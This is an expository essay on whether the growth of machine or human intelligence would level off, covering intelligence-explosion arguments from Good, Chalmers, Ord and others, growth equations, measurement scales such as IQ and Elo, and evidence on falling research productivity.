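# Whether intelligence growth levels off: diminishing returns and the limits of biological brains

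## What it means for intelligence to level off

Several writers on the future of intelligence expect its growth to level off. They mean that gains in ability, whether from machines that improve themselves or from people who enhance their brains, will get smaller and may eventually stop. The opposite expectation is an intelligence explosion, in which capability grows very fast because each system helps build a more capable successor. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement.

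The statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

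David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out the steps. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better at design than they are, so it can build a machine more intelligent than any they could build, including itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor. The argument depends mostly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Without this assumption the conclusion does not follow, because each machine could be more intelligent than the last, forever, without any of them passing a fixed level.

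Chalmers closes the gap by requiring each generation to improve on the previous one by at least a fixed ratio. The loop then does not need to run forever. If a hundredfold increase counts as superintelligence, and each generation improves on the last by 10 percent, 49 generations are enough. A limit on intelligence would therefore defeat the argument only if it were too close to the human level to allow those 49 generations.

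People could conceivably go through the same loop. Chalmers lists genetic, pharmacological, surgical and educational ways to enhance a brain, along with implants and better environments for thinking. An enhanced person might find further methods that nobody finds today, use them to become more intelligent, and repeat the process. But he suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because biological processing is probably limited in speed and the brain's architecture may impose other limits.

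One argument against unlimited growth is that successive gains shrink, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. The easy improvements come first and later ones take more work, so a more intelligent designer may still make less progress than its predecessor.

Another argument is that any one technical approach eventually reaches its limits, and if the next approach is not ready by then, progress stalls until it is.

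Another argument is that brains in particular may have a built-in peak that enhancement could approach but not pass, because neurons obey physical limits and evolved under constraints.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and I. J. Good broadly expect an intelligence explosion, or "singularity", a looser term for much the same thing. Doubters include the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the forecaster Theodore Modis, the AI researcher Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), and the philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

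The doubters deny different things. Allen disputed Kurzweil's date, claiming that there would be no singularity by 2045, according to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years and rejected only the runaway growth afterwards. Thorstad is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their growth would then keep accelerating until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

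### Slowing, stalling and stopping

"Levelling off" covers several different patterns, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another. Small series of numbers make the differences plain. Suppose for the moment that intelligence has a scale on which 100 is the starting level and 200 is twice as much. (Whether any such scale exists is a separate problem, which comes up below.)

Slowing growth means that each gain is smaller than the one before. Let the first generation gain 60 units, the second a half of 60, the third a third of 60, and so on:

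100, 160, 190, 210, 225, 237 ...

These gains shrink at every step, but the series eventually passes every level. However, getting from 100 to 1,000 this way takes about 1.8 million generations, so people living through it could think growth had stopped even though it has no limit.

A plateau is a period in which growth is close to zero, whether or not it later resumes:

100, 130, 160, 161, 161, 162, 190, 230 ...

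An observer with only the first six numbers could not tell whether growth was over. The later numbers show whether it was, but in practice people have to argue about a plateau while they are still in it, before they have those numbers.

A ceiling is a level that a given kind of system cannot pass. Walsh gives the standard illustration, in which each improvement is half the size of the last:

100, 150, 175, 187.5, 193.75 ...

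Each number is higher than the last, but none reaches 200. A machine like this could improve itself an infinite number of times without ever doubling its intelligence. Gains that halve each time add up to twice the first gain, so the ceiling depends on the size of that first gain. If it were 10 units, the ceiling would be 120. Chalmers describes a similar case in percentages, with an increase of 10 percent followed by 5 percent and then 2.5 percent. If the halving continues, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above its starting point.

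In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technology writer Ramez Naam also arrives at a doubling, but by a different argument. He supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of the intelligence wanted. A system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40 percent better than itself. That successor could design one only 19 percent better again, and the series would level off at twice the intelligence of the first system.

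Gains shrink in both the series with a ceiling and the series without one, but they shrink faster in the series with a ceiling. Gains of a half, a third, a quarter of the first gain, and so on, add up without limit, while gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth, and so on, do not. So evidence that progress has become harder does not by itself show that a ceiling exists. The examples from Walsh, Chalmers and Naam do not show that a ceiling is likely either, because each author chose how fast the gains shrink. The examples do show that Good's conclusion needs more than the premise that each machine can build a better one.

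A pseudo-maximum is a peak that comes from the constraints of one kind of system and not from the limits of intelligence as such. Take one series for brains, with every possible enhancement, and another for machines that work on some different principle:

Brains: 100, 120, 130, 134, 135, 135 ...

Machines: 5, 20, 60, 130, 240, 400 ...

No amount of work on brains will raise their intelligence above 135, but that limit doesn't apply to the machines. Someone who had studied only brains might well mistake 135 for the highest intelligence possible.

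Chalmers discusses a related worry, that intelligence could get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change to a mind makes it less intelligent even though a very different mind would be more intelligent. Human intelligence could be at such a point. He thinks designers are unlikely to get stuck there, because minds can vary in so many ways that some small change would probably still be an improvement, and because designers who see a promising but very different design can move to it directly, without building the designs in between. He does not claim to have ruled the worry out.

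### Exponential growth and the S-curve

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in every period, so the amount added keeps getting larger, as with compound interest. It can still be slow. Thorstad points out that a quantity growing by 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger, whereas one that doubles every two years takes twenty. For this reason, most models of an intelligence explosion assume faster-than-exponential growth, in which the percentage itself keeps rising.

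Thorstad also distinguishes relative growth, the percentage change, from absolute growth, the amount added. In the series 100, 110, 120, 130, the absolute gain stays at 10, while the relative gain falls from 10 percent to 9.1 and then 8.3. Writers who agree on the facts can therefore describe the same series as either steady progress or a slowdown.

An S-curve begins almost exponentially and flattens towards a limit. In its best-known form, the logistic curve, the percentage rate of growth falls in proportion to the room that is left. Suppose the limit is 1,000 and the quantity starts at 10, nearly doubling at first:

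10, 20, 39, 77, 149, 275, 474, 724, 924, 994 ...

Pure doubling would give 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640, 1,280. The two series stay within 4 percent of each other for the first three steps, a gap smaller than the error in many real measurements, and diverge clearly only later. The largest single gain, from 474 to 724, comes around the middle of the curve, so progress looks most impressive in absolute terms just before the slowdown becomes obvious. Because the early data fit both curves closely and give little indication of where the limit lies, a good exponential fit is weak evidence either that growth will last or that it will stop soon.

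Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. For much of that time, its growth was exponential or faster. A well-known model from 1960 extended the trend and predicted an infinite population in 2026. The actual figure in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and the 2019 United Nations projections that Thorstad cites had it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example shows that growth can level off after accelerating for a long time, but it doesn't show whether the growth of intelligence would do the same.

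Technologies often follow S-curves too, so a plateau may mean only that progress in one technology has levelled off before the next takes off. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds, in part, that the next technology reliably arrives in time to sustain overall growth.

### What an IQ score can and cannot measure

The series above all used an imaginary scale. The most familiar real one, the intelligence quotient or IQ, works differently. The publisher of an IQ test gives it to a large sample of people, usually grouped by age, and ranks their results. The publisher then converts the ranks to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. (The standard deviation measures spread. About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean, here between 85 and 115.) About 2.3 percent of people score 130 or higher, and about one in 260 scores 140 or higher.

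An IQ score reports a person's position within a population, not an amount of intelligence, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. The ratio depends on the numbers chosen for the scale. If publishers had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score about 767 and 300, and the first would seem more than two and a half times as intelligent as the second. Similarly, 40 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 20. Going from 100 to 120 and going from 120 to 140 are both gains of 20 IQ points, but nothing in the construction of the scale guarantees that they are equal gains in the ability to solve problems.

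A claim such as "each generation will be 10 percent more intelligent" therefore has no meaning in IQ points. A population's average IQ also cannot rise if test publishers keep resetting the mean to 100. Detecting a change requires comparing people against an old standard, as Walsh notes. If scores followed the bell curve exactly, the highest-ranked of 8 billion people would have an IQ of about 195, but that number depends on the size of the population and doesn't measure how good a brain could be. A machine that outperformed everyone would rank first, no matter how large its lead.

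The difficulty goes beyond IQ. Walsh observes that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale. The series 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 grows tenfold at each step, but on a logarithmic scale, which counts the powers of ten, it becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it does not, so he restricts his own argument to measures that fit reasonably well with what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

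Changing the scale can change whether growth is slowing, but not whether a system ever passes a given level, provided the new scale keeps the same order from worse to better. Claims about ceilings and pseudo-maxima therefore raise fewer measurement problems than claims about diminishing returns, but they are harder to test because they concern what a system could never do.

Chalmers avoids this problem by restating the argument in terms of particular capacities, such as the ability to write programs, rather than intelligence in general. An explosion then requires a capacity such that systems with more of it can create systems with even more. It also requires a link between that capacity and the things people care about, such as scientific discovery. Growth could therefore fall short in another way, if programming ability rose sharply but the abilities it was supposed to improve rose only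 a little. Chalmers regards the strength of such links as an open question.

Chalmers does not count faster thinking as greater intelligence, but he notes that a modest rise in intelligence together with a large rise in speed would produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Unlike IQ, speed has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that a machine that finishes the same work in half the time is twice as fast.

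## How returns and cycle time decide whether a self-improving system slows or stops

Whether a self-improving system speeds up or slows down depends on how much each gain in capability adds to the rate of further gains. Economists and AI forecasters often express this with a differential equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the system's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it increases, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. If p is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of improvement. If p is 0.5, doubling capability raises the rate by only about 41 percent. If p is 0, the rate never changes, and if p is negative, improvement slows as capability grows.

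Suppose that A starts at 1 and that k is 1. Every system then begins by improving at the same rate, but they soon diverge:

| Growth exponent p | A at time 1 | A at time 1.9 | A at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | none: A becomes infinite at time 2 |

A curve that becomes infinite at a finite time has a singularity in the mathematical sense, which is narrower than futurists' use of the word. The computer scientist Ed Felten saw no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. Toby Ord was not sure that anyone in the field believes a real capability would become infinite (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). People who use these models usually mean that the curve would fit well for a while, perhaps across a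 very large range of capabilities, until some other process took over.

For any p below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as capability rises. With p = 0.5, it drops to a tenth of its starting value by the time capability has grown a hundredfold. But growth never stops, because kA^p is positive whenever A is. Even with p = −1, A eventually passes every level, reaching 4.6 at time 10, 14 at time 100 and 45 at time 1,000.

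A value of p below 1 therefore neither implies a ceiling nor rules one out. Ord points out that diminishing returns never halt growth in these models, and that this is only because the modellers chose such a simple formula. With other formulas, growth can easily level off.

For growth to stop, the equation needs a further term. The logistic equation, which produces the S-curve, has one. With a limit of 100, it is:

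dA/dt = A − A²/100

When A is 1, the second term removes only 1 percent of the growth. When A is 50 it removes half, and when A is 100 it removes all of it. Starting from 1, A takes these values at times 0, 1, 2 and so on:

1, 2.7, 6.9, 16.9, 35.5, 60.0, 80.3 ...

At time 10 it is 99.6, whereas it would have been about 22,000 without the second term.

A modeller can add the same kind of term to an equation with p above 1, so explosive growth and a ceiling are compatible. In that case p describes growth well below the ceiling, and the extra term describes what happens near it. Ord suggests the extra term might represent a system running out of room for improvement as it approaches some kind of perfection, or one straining under its own growing size and complexity. Complexity could halt growth long before the system reached the best possible design.

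A temporary stall requires a different condition, such as k falling when one technology reaches its limits and recovering when the next one arrives.

### Deriving the exponent from research

The value of p depends on how research works. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology that many models of AI progress now use:

dA/dt = δL^a A^(1−b)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent a, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If a is 0.8, twice as many researchers produce only 74 percent more. The exponent b, which is greater than zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If b is 0.4, the growth rate of technology falls by 24 percent each time its level doubles, given the same number of researchers.

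With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − b, which is below 1, so progress slows in percentage terms.

The result can be very different if AI does the research. Ord describes a model in which A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. The amount of AI labour is then the available computing power multiplied by A. If computing power stays constant, L is proportional to A, and substituting A for L gives:

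dA/dt ∝ A^a × A^(1−b) = A^(1+a−b)

The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + a − b. It is above 1 if a is greater than b, that is, if the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next one.

Many forecasts use another number, the returns ratio r, which equals a/b. If research input grows steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative input. Dividing both sides of Jones's equation by A shows why. The percentage growth rate of A is δL^a/A^b, which stays constant only if L^a and A^b grow at the same rate. Each doubling of labour multiplies L^a by 2^a, so A must double a/b times for A^b to grow by the same factor.

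When AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research labour. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the added labour is enough for more than one further doubling, and slows if r is below 1. Because b is positive, r = a/b and p = 1 + a − b are each above 1 exactly when a is greater than b, so the conditions "p above 1" and "r above 1" are equivalent.

For example, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4 give r = 2 and p = 1.4. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.5 and p is 0.6. Away from 1, however, r and p measure different things. Values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.05 also give r = 2, but p is only 1.05. Starting from A = 1 with a rate constant of 1, the system with p = 1.4 reaches its singularity at time 2.5 and the system with p = 1.05 at time 20. (In Ord's paper, the letter r stands for the growth exponent p, not for the ratio a/b.)

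Ideas get harder to find in all of these examples, including the explosive ones, so the historical evidence on b cannot settle the question without a value for a. Estimates of r for AI software are meant to account for both.

The derivation also assumes that AI supplies all the research labour and that research needs no other input that grows more slowly. Ord says that a rise in efficiency is, strictly speaking, a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the model includes more AI researchers but not cleverer ones. He regards this as roughly a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

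### Arguments about how fast gains shrink

Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds to p = 1 if every generation takes the same time. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he thinks a 10 percent gain would, if anything, lead to a next gain of more than 10 percent. He cites Alan Turing as an example. He thinks Turing's design ability differed relatively little from an average person's, yet Turing helped create the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

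Thorstad objects that the Turing example is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. Skeptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. He also argues that intelligence is different from the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but far less able to design a computer. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some class of systems and for a limited number of generations, which makes it easier to satisfy. But the Turing example predates those generations, so the thesis is still an assumption about them.

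Walsh's halving series, 100, 150, 175 and so on, is an assumption of the opposite kind. Each gain in it equals half of the distance that remains to 200:

gain = (200 − A)/2

Written this way, the rule plainly includes the ceiling. Walsh supports the series by observing that AI systems often improve easily at first and then run into great difficulties. This is a reason to expect gains to shrink, but not to expect them to halve each time.

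In a reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, pointed to the harmonic series:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + ...

Its terms shrink in the same way as the gains in the earlier series that had no ceiling, so its sum has no limit either. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, had written in 2015 that diminishing returns would set in quickly once a system had found its easy improvements. His later reply is mathematically correct, but it gives little reason to expect an explosion, because the sum takes about 272 million terms to reach 20. Yampolskiy also suggested that a system's discoveries might become more valuable as it improved, and that returns were therefore just as likely not to diminish. He gave no evidence that the two possibilities are equally likely.

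Felten proposed a pattern between these extremes in a post for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Computing power had grown by about 60 percent a year for several decades, and chess algorithms had improved at a similar pace. Yet the ratings of the best chess programs had risen in a straight line for more than 30 years. If designing machines is like playing chess, he reasoned, the rate of improvement might be proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence.

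Under that assumption, a machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 would improve only twice as fast as a machine with an intelligence of 1,000. Intelligence would never stop growing, but it would grow roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten admitted that nobody can know whether machine design resembles chess in this way, though he found it very plausible.

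In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that the rate at which intelligence grows equals "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving a system, divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's model of explosive growth, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double for the first time, reaches a thousand times its starting level just over ten months later, and becomes infinite at month 18.

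Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, asked what would happen if recalcitrance rose with intelligence. Suppose a system's effort to improve itself is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential, and the growth exponent p is 1. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out, growth approaches a straight line, and p falls to 0. If recalcitrance rises only with the square root of intelligence, p is 0.5.

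Benthall wrote that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance. That seems too strong, since according to Thorstad, Bostrom concedes that improvements to computer emulations of human brains may soon meet diminishing returns. In any case, linear growth has no upper limit.

Benthall's separate argument for actual limits concerns prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can become more accurate only until its calculations are perfect, and faster only up to the speed of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve its starting assumptions, because only evidence could show which assumptions are better. Recalcitrance becomes infinite at each of these limits, so growth stops there, as it does in the logistic equation.

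Data is the only factor Benthall finds no bound for, and a system has to get new data from the outside world. His argument is a good reason to expect a ceiling for a program that works alone with fixed hardware and data. A system with access to a laboratory or a chip factory could go further, but experiments and factories take time.

### The time each generation takes

A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Developers have to design, train and test a model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that earlier models of explosive growth neglected it.

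In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion driven by shrinking generation times. Suppose that researchers are programs running on the computers they improve. Suppose also that computer speed doubles after every two years of research, as the researchers experience time. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The entire infinite series of doublings takes four years. Chalmers, who calls this a speed explosion, adds a 10 percent gain in intelligence to each step. Both speed and intelligence would then pass every finite level within four years, although he notes that the laws of physics would prevent the process from going on forever.

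Ord generalises the example. He proves that a system that improves in steps reaches a singularity only if it meets two conditions.

The generation times must shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, because it allows infinitely many steps in a finite time, as in Zeno's paradoxes. Generations of 12, 6, 3 months and so on, each half as long as the last, take 24 months in all. Generations of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on, where the nth lasts 12/n months, also shrink toward zero, but their total grows without limit.

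The gains must also add up without limit, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition. Constant gains of one unit per generation meet this condition, and so do the shrinking gains of Yampolskiy's harmonic series. Walsh's halving gains do not, because their total stays finite however short the generations become.

A system that fails either condition cannot compensate by doing better on the other. Suppose that each generation takes one unit of time and adds A² to capability. Starting from 1, A grows like this:

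1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 ...

The continuous version of the same rule, with p = 2, reaches infinity at time 1. When A grows in steps of fixed length, it is finite at every time, because only finitely many steps have taken place and each added a finite amount. It still grows faster than exponentially.

Continuous models can also produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, but only for a narrow range of equations, such as dA/dt = A log A. Ord reports that Kurzweil favoured this equation in a 2003 exchange because it avoids infinity. In models where each generation takes time, Ord expects this kind of growth by default.

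Whether a system has a mathematical singularity can be a poor guide to what people would see. In one of Ord's examples, which has no singularity, the nth generation takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches a 620-digit number after four generations, or about 2.1 units of time. In another example, which has a singularity at about time 100, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. After a million generations and 13.5 units of time, A has grown by only about 14. Anyone living through the early part of both processes would consider the first system far more explosive.

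Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips, could take decades. Designing better pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that organises a model's work, may take only seconds. But Ord expects improvements from the quick cycles to run out soon if nothing else about the system changes, and rewriting a scaffold leaves the underlying model the same.

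Thorstad makes a related argument about bottlenecks, which he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If a tenth of the time a process takes cannot be shortened, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. For example, if a generation takes 12 months and a tenth of that time goes to work that greater intelligence cannot speed up, a generation can never take less than 1.2 months.

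If each generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, capability grows by 10 percent a year at first. Growth accelerates as AI shortens the cycle, until the cycle reaches its floor at ten generations a year. From then on, capability grows exponentially by about 159 percent a year, doubling roughly every nine months instead of every seven years. If each generation added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth would be linear once the cycle reached its floor. If the percentage gain kept rising, growth could remain faster than exponential, as in the series 1, 2, 6, 42, but it still could not reach a singularity.

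Ord considers the case with fixed percentage gains quite plausible, and he describes the phases such an explosion might go through. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generation times approach their floor, the growth rate stops rising, and growth settles into a new and much steeper exponential. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling, of which Ord lists several possible kinds, and growth levels off, so the last part of the process is an S-curve.

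The process could still be fast or dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Ord's analysis also implies that an explosion is harder to recognise than the simple power-law model suggests. If a measure grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, that model implies a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would never reach one. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the forecaster makes strong assumptions about the growth equation. Returns measured over some range of capability are therefore only limited evidence. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

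### Elo ratings and odds

Every value of p also depends on the scale used for A. Chess is a useful example because it has two good scales. Players normally use Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 percent of the points, or odds of about 1.78 to 1. Another 100 points multiply the odds by 1.78 again, so 400 points multiply them by 10. A program's strength can therefore be expressed either as a rating or as its odds against a fixed opponent, here one rated 2,000:

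Elo rating: 2,000, 2,400, 2,800, 3,200 ...

Odds: 1, 10, 100, 1,000 ...

If these results come from four successive decades, progress is linear in Elo ratings and exponential in odds. Both measures give the same predictions about who will win. In the growth equation, p is 0 for the ratings and 1 for the odds.

In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted that the scales are mathematically equivalent but argued that Elo is the more natural measure of skill. Chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the United States Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. That is a good reason to use Elo for chess tournaments, but a weaker reason to think that equal steps in Elo are equal steps in intelligence, or in whatever ability allows a machine to design a better machine. Ord finds it unclear which description is best, and he doubts that there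 is always a fact of the matter.

Some conclusions hold on both of these scales. If a rating became infinite at some date, the odds would too, so Ord's test for a singularity gives the same result on either.

The same is true of a ceiling, and chess has one because no player can do better than perfect play. CITP gives a simple argument for how close a strong program must be. Suppose a program makes a mistake in 1 percent of its moves and a game lasts 50 moves. It then plays about half its games without a mistake, and it draws those games against a perfect player. Even if it loses all the others, it scores 25 percent, which puts it within about 200 Elo points of perfection. Felten used research by Ken Regan to estimate the maximum rating at around 3,600, though this figure is much less certain than the existence of a maximum. The best programs were then at about 3,400 to 3,500 and improving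 by some 50 points a year, so he expected them to level off within a few years.

A singularity on one scale, however, may not be a singularity on another. Ord gives the example of a machine's average time between mistakes. If the machine becomes perfectly reliable, this time becomes infinite, but its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. An infinite score on the first scale would mean that the machine had mastered a particular kind of task, not that its intelligence was infinite.

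The choice of scale also affects one of Thorstad's arguments for diminishing returns. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues which found exponential growth in computing power but only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He invites defenders of an intelligence explosion to name measures that show exponential improvement. The odds of beating a fixed opponent are such a measure for chess and Go. For the other tasks, defenders would have to find a different measure and explain why it is natural.

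Felten's logarithmic argument changes in the same way. Chess programs gained 50 Elo points a year, which raised their odds of winning by about a third annually, while computing power grew 60 percent a year. Measured by these odds, strength rose roughly as computing power to the power of 0.6, or about 0.3 if the similar growth in algorithms also counts as an input. If the 0.6 exponent held for machine design, p would be about 0.6, and intelligence would grow faster than the square of time instead of barely faster than a straight line.

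## Why improvements get harder to find

In Charles Jones's research equation, the exponent b stands for ideas getting harder to find. Economists have several explanations for this, and some would apply to machines more than others would.

### Easy discoveries, duplicated work and longer training

One explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first. Economists call this "fishing out". Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The fish in the shallows are caught quickly, and the rest are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer.

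Discoveries would become rarer even if nobody could tell in advance which ones were easy. Suppose engineers try designs at random and keep the best one so far. After 9 tries, the chance that the next design will beat all the others is 1 in 10. After 999 tries, it is 1 in 1,000. If the first design counts as a record, the expected number of records after n tries is the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which is about 7.5 for a thousand tries and 14.4 for a million. Each doubling of the number of tries adds about 0.7 records, so the engineers need exponentially more tries to keep setting records at a steady pace. They never stop setting records, but each new one may be a smaller improvement than the last.

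Researchers also duplicate one another's work. Suppose ten equally promising ideas are open and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers will cover about 6.5 ideas on average, and twenty will cover about 8.8, so doubling the number of researchers raises the number of ideas covered by only about 35 percent. This loss depends on how many people are working at the same time and how well they coordinate, whereas fishing out depends on how much earlier researchers have found.

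The economist Benjamin Jones proposed another explanation, the "burden of knowledge", in a 2009 paper. Each generation is born knowing nothing and has more to learn than the last. Young researchers can train for longer, but this leaves fewer years for original work. Someone who starts at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of their career. Researchers can also learn a narrower field, but then they need colleagues who know the rest.

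Jones looked for these responses in the patent records of many inventors. Over time, inventors were older when they got their first patent, specialised more, and worked in larger teams. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with more to learn, while age at first invention varied little between fields. His model predicts both results. Larger teams could have other causes, such as cheaper communication, but the three trends together fit his explanation well.

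### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much harder research has become. (The Jones among them is Charles.) They defined research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the research effort behind it:

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so it includes equipment and materials as well as people.

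The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. With continuous compounding, this is a growth rate of 35 percent a year. The rate stayed about the same from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If the number of researchers in 1971 counts as 1, productivity fell from 35 in 1971 to 35/18 = 1.9 in 2014, a drop of 94 percent, or almost 7 percent a year.

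Crops show a similar pattern, according to an account of the study in the magazine Asterisk. Yields of major US crops grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort on them rose 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Bloom and colleagues also measured progress in medicine, by counting new drugs and the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease, and at individual firms, by growth in measures such as sales and employment. Research productivity usually fell in these cases too.

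In the US economy, research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity has grown more slowly. Productivity growth here means growth in output that does not come from more labour or capital. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year, halving every 13 or 14 years, so the country would have to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

The declines for chips and for the whole economy look alike, but the gains that went with them were very different. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21.5 times, while research effort doubled only 4.2 times. Each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. Crop yields rose by only about 80 percent in 40 years, which is less than one doubling, while effort doubled between 2.6 and 4.6 times. These figures give a rough value for the returns ratio r, the number of doublings gained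 per doubling of research input:

| Case | Rise in research effort | Approximate returns ratio r |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 18-fold | 5 |
| Crop yields | 6-fold to 24-fold | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| US economy | about 20-fold | 0.3 to 0.4 |

Research productivity can therefore fall far while r stays well above 1. But a high r leads to acceleration only if each doubling of the technology also doubles the research effort. Denser chips made engineers more productive, but they did not double the number of engineers.

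### Disputes over the measure

Estimates of research effort vary widely. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported, from an earlier version of the study, that the effort behind chips had risen 78-fold since 1971, not 18-fold. That figure would make r for chips about 3.4 instead of 5. The size of the decline is uncertain, but r is well above 1 on either estimate.

A more basic objection is that Bloom and colleagues expect too much of researchers, because they count progress as steady only if the percentage gain stays the same. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, points out that a doubling today adds far more density than one did in 1970. If a chip in 1971 had a density of 1, the next doubling added 1 unit. In 2014, the next doubling would add about 3 million units and take 18 times more effort than in 1971. Measured in units of density,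 researchers had become about 165,000 times more productive.

Both calculations are correct. As the OECD notes in a review of the debate, the dispute is about which metric is appropriate. Both measures imply that with a fixed number of researchers, chip density would keep rising by larger and larger amounts, but by a smaller percentage each year. Neither gives any sign of a ceiling.

The measure also combines different causes. If twice as many researchers produce only 74 percent more because they duplicate work, as in the earlier example with a = 0.8, then 18 times as many produce only about ten times as much. Duplicated work would then explain part of the 18-fold decline, and ideas would have become only about ten times harder to find.

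Other critics object that the study infers ideas from output. If a seed company invented better seeds that farmers never bought, yields might stagnate even though ideas were as easy to find as ever. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted ideas more directly, using the patents of all US firms over 45 years. The average number of patents per unit of R&D had risen, and they found no systematic evidence of a long-term decline in patenting after accounting for research inputs. Patents were still linked to growth in a firm's output per worker, and the fall in firms' growth was in the part that patents did not explain.

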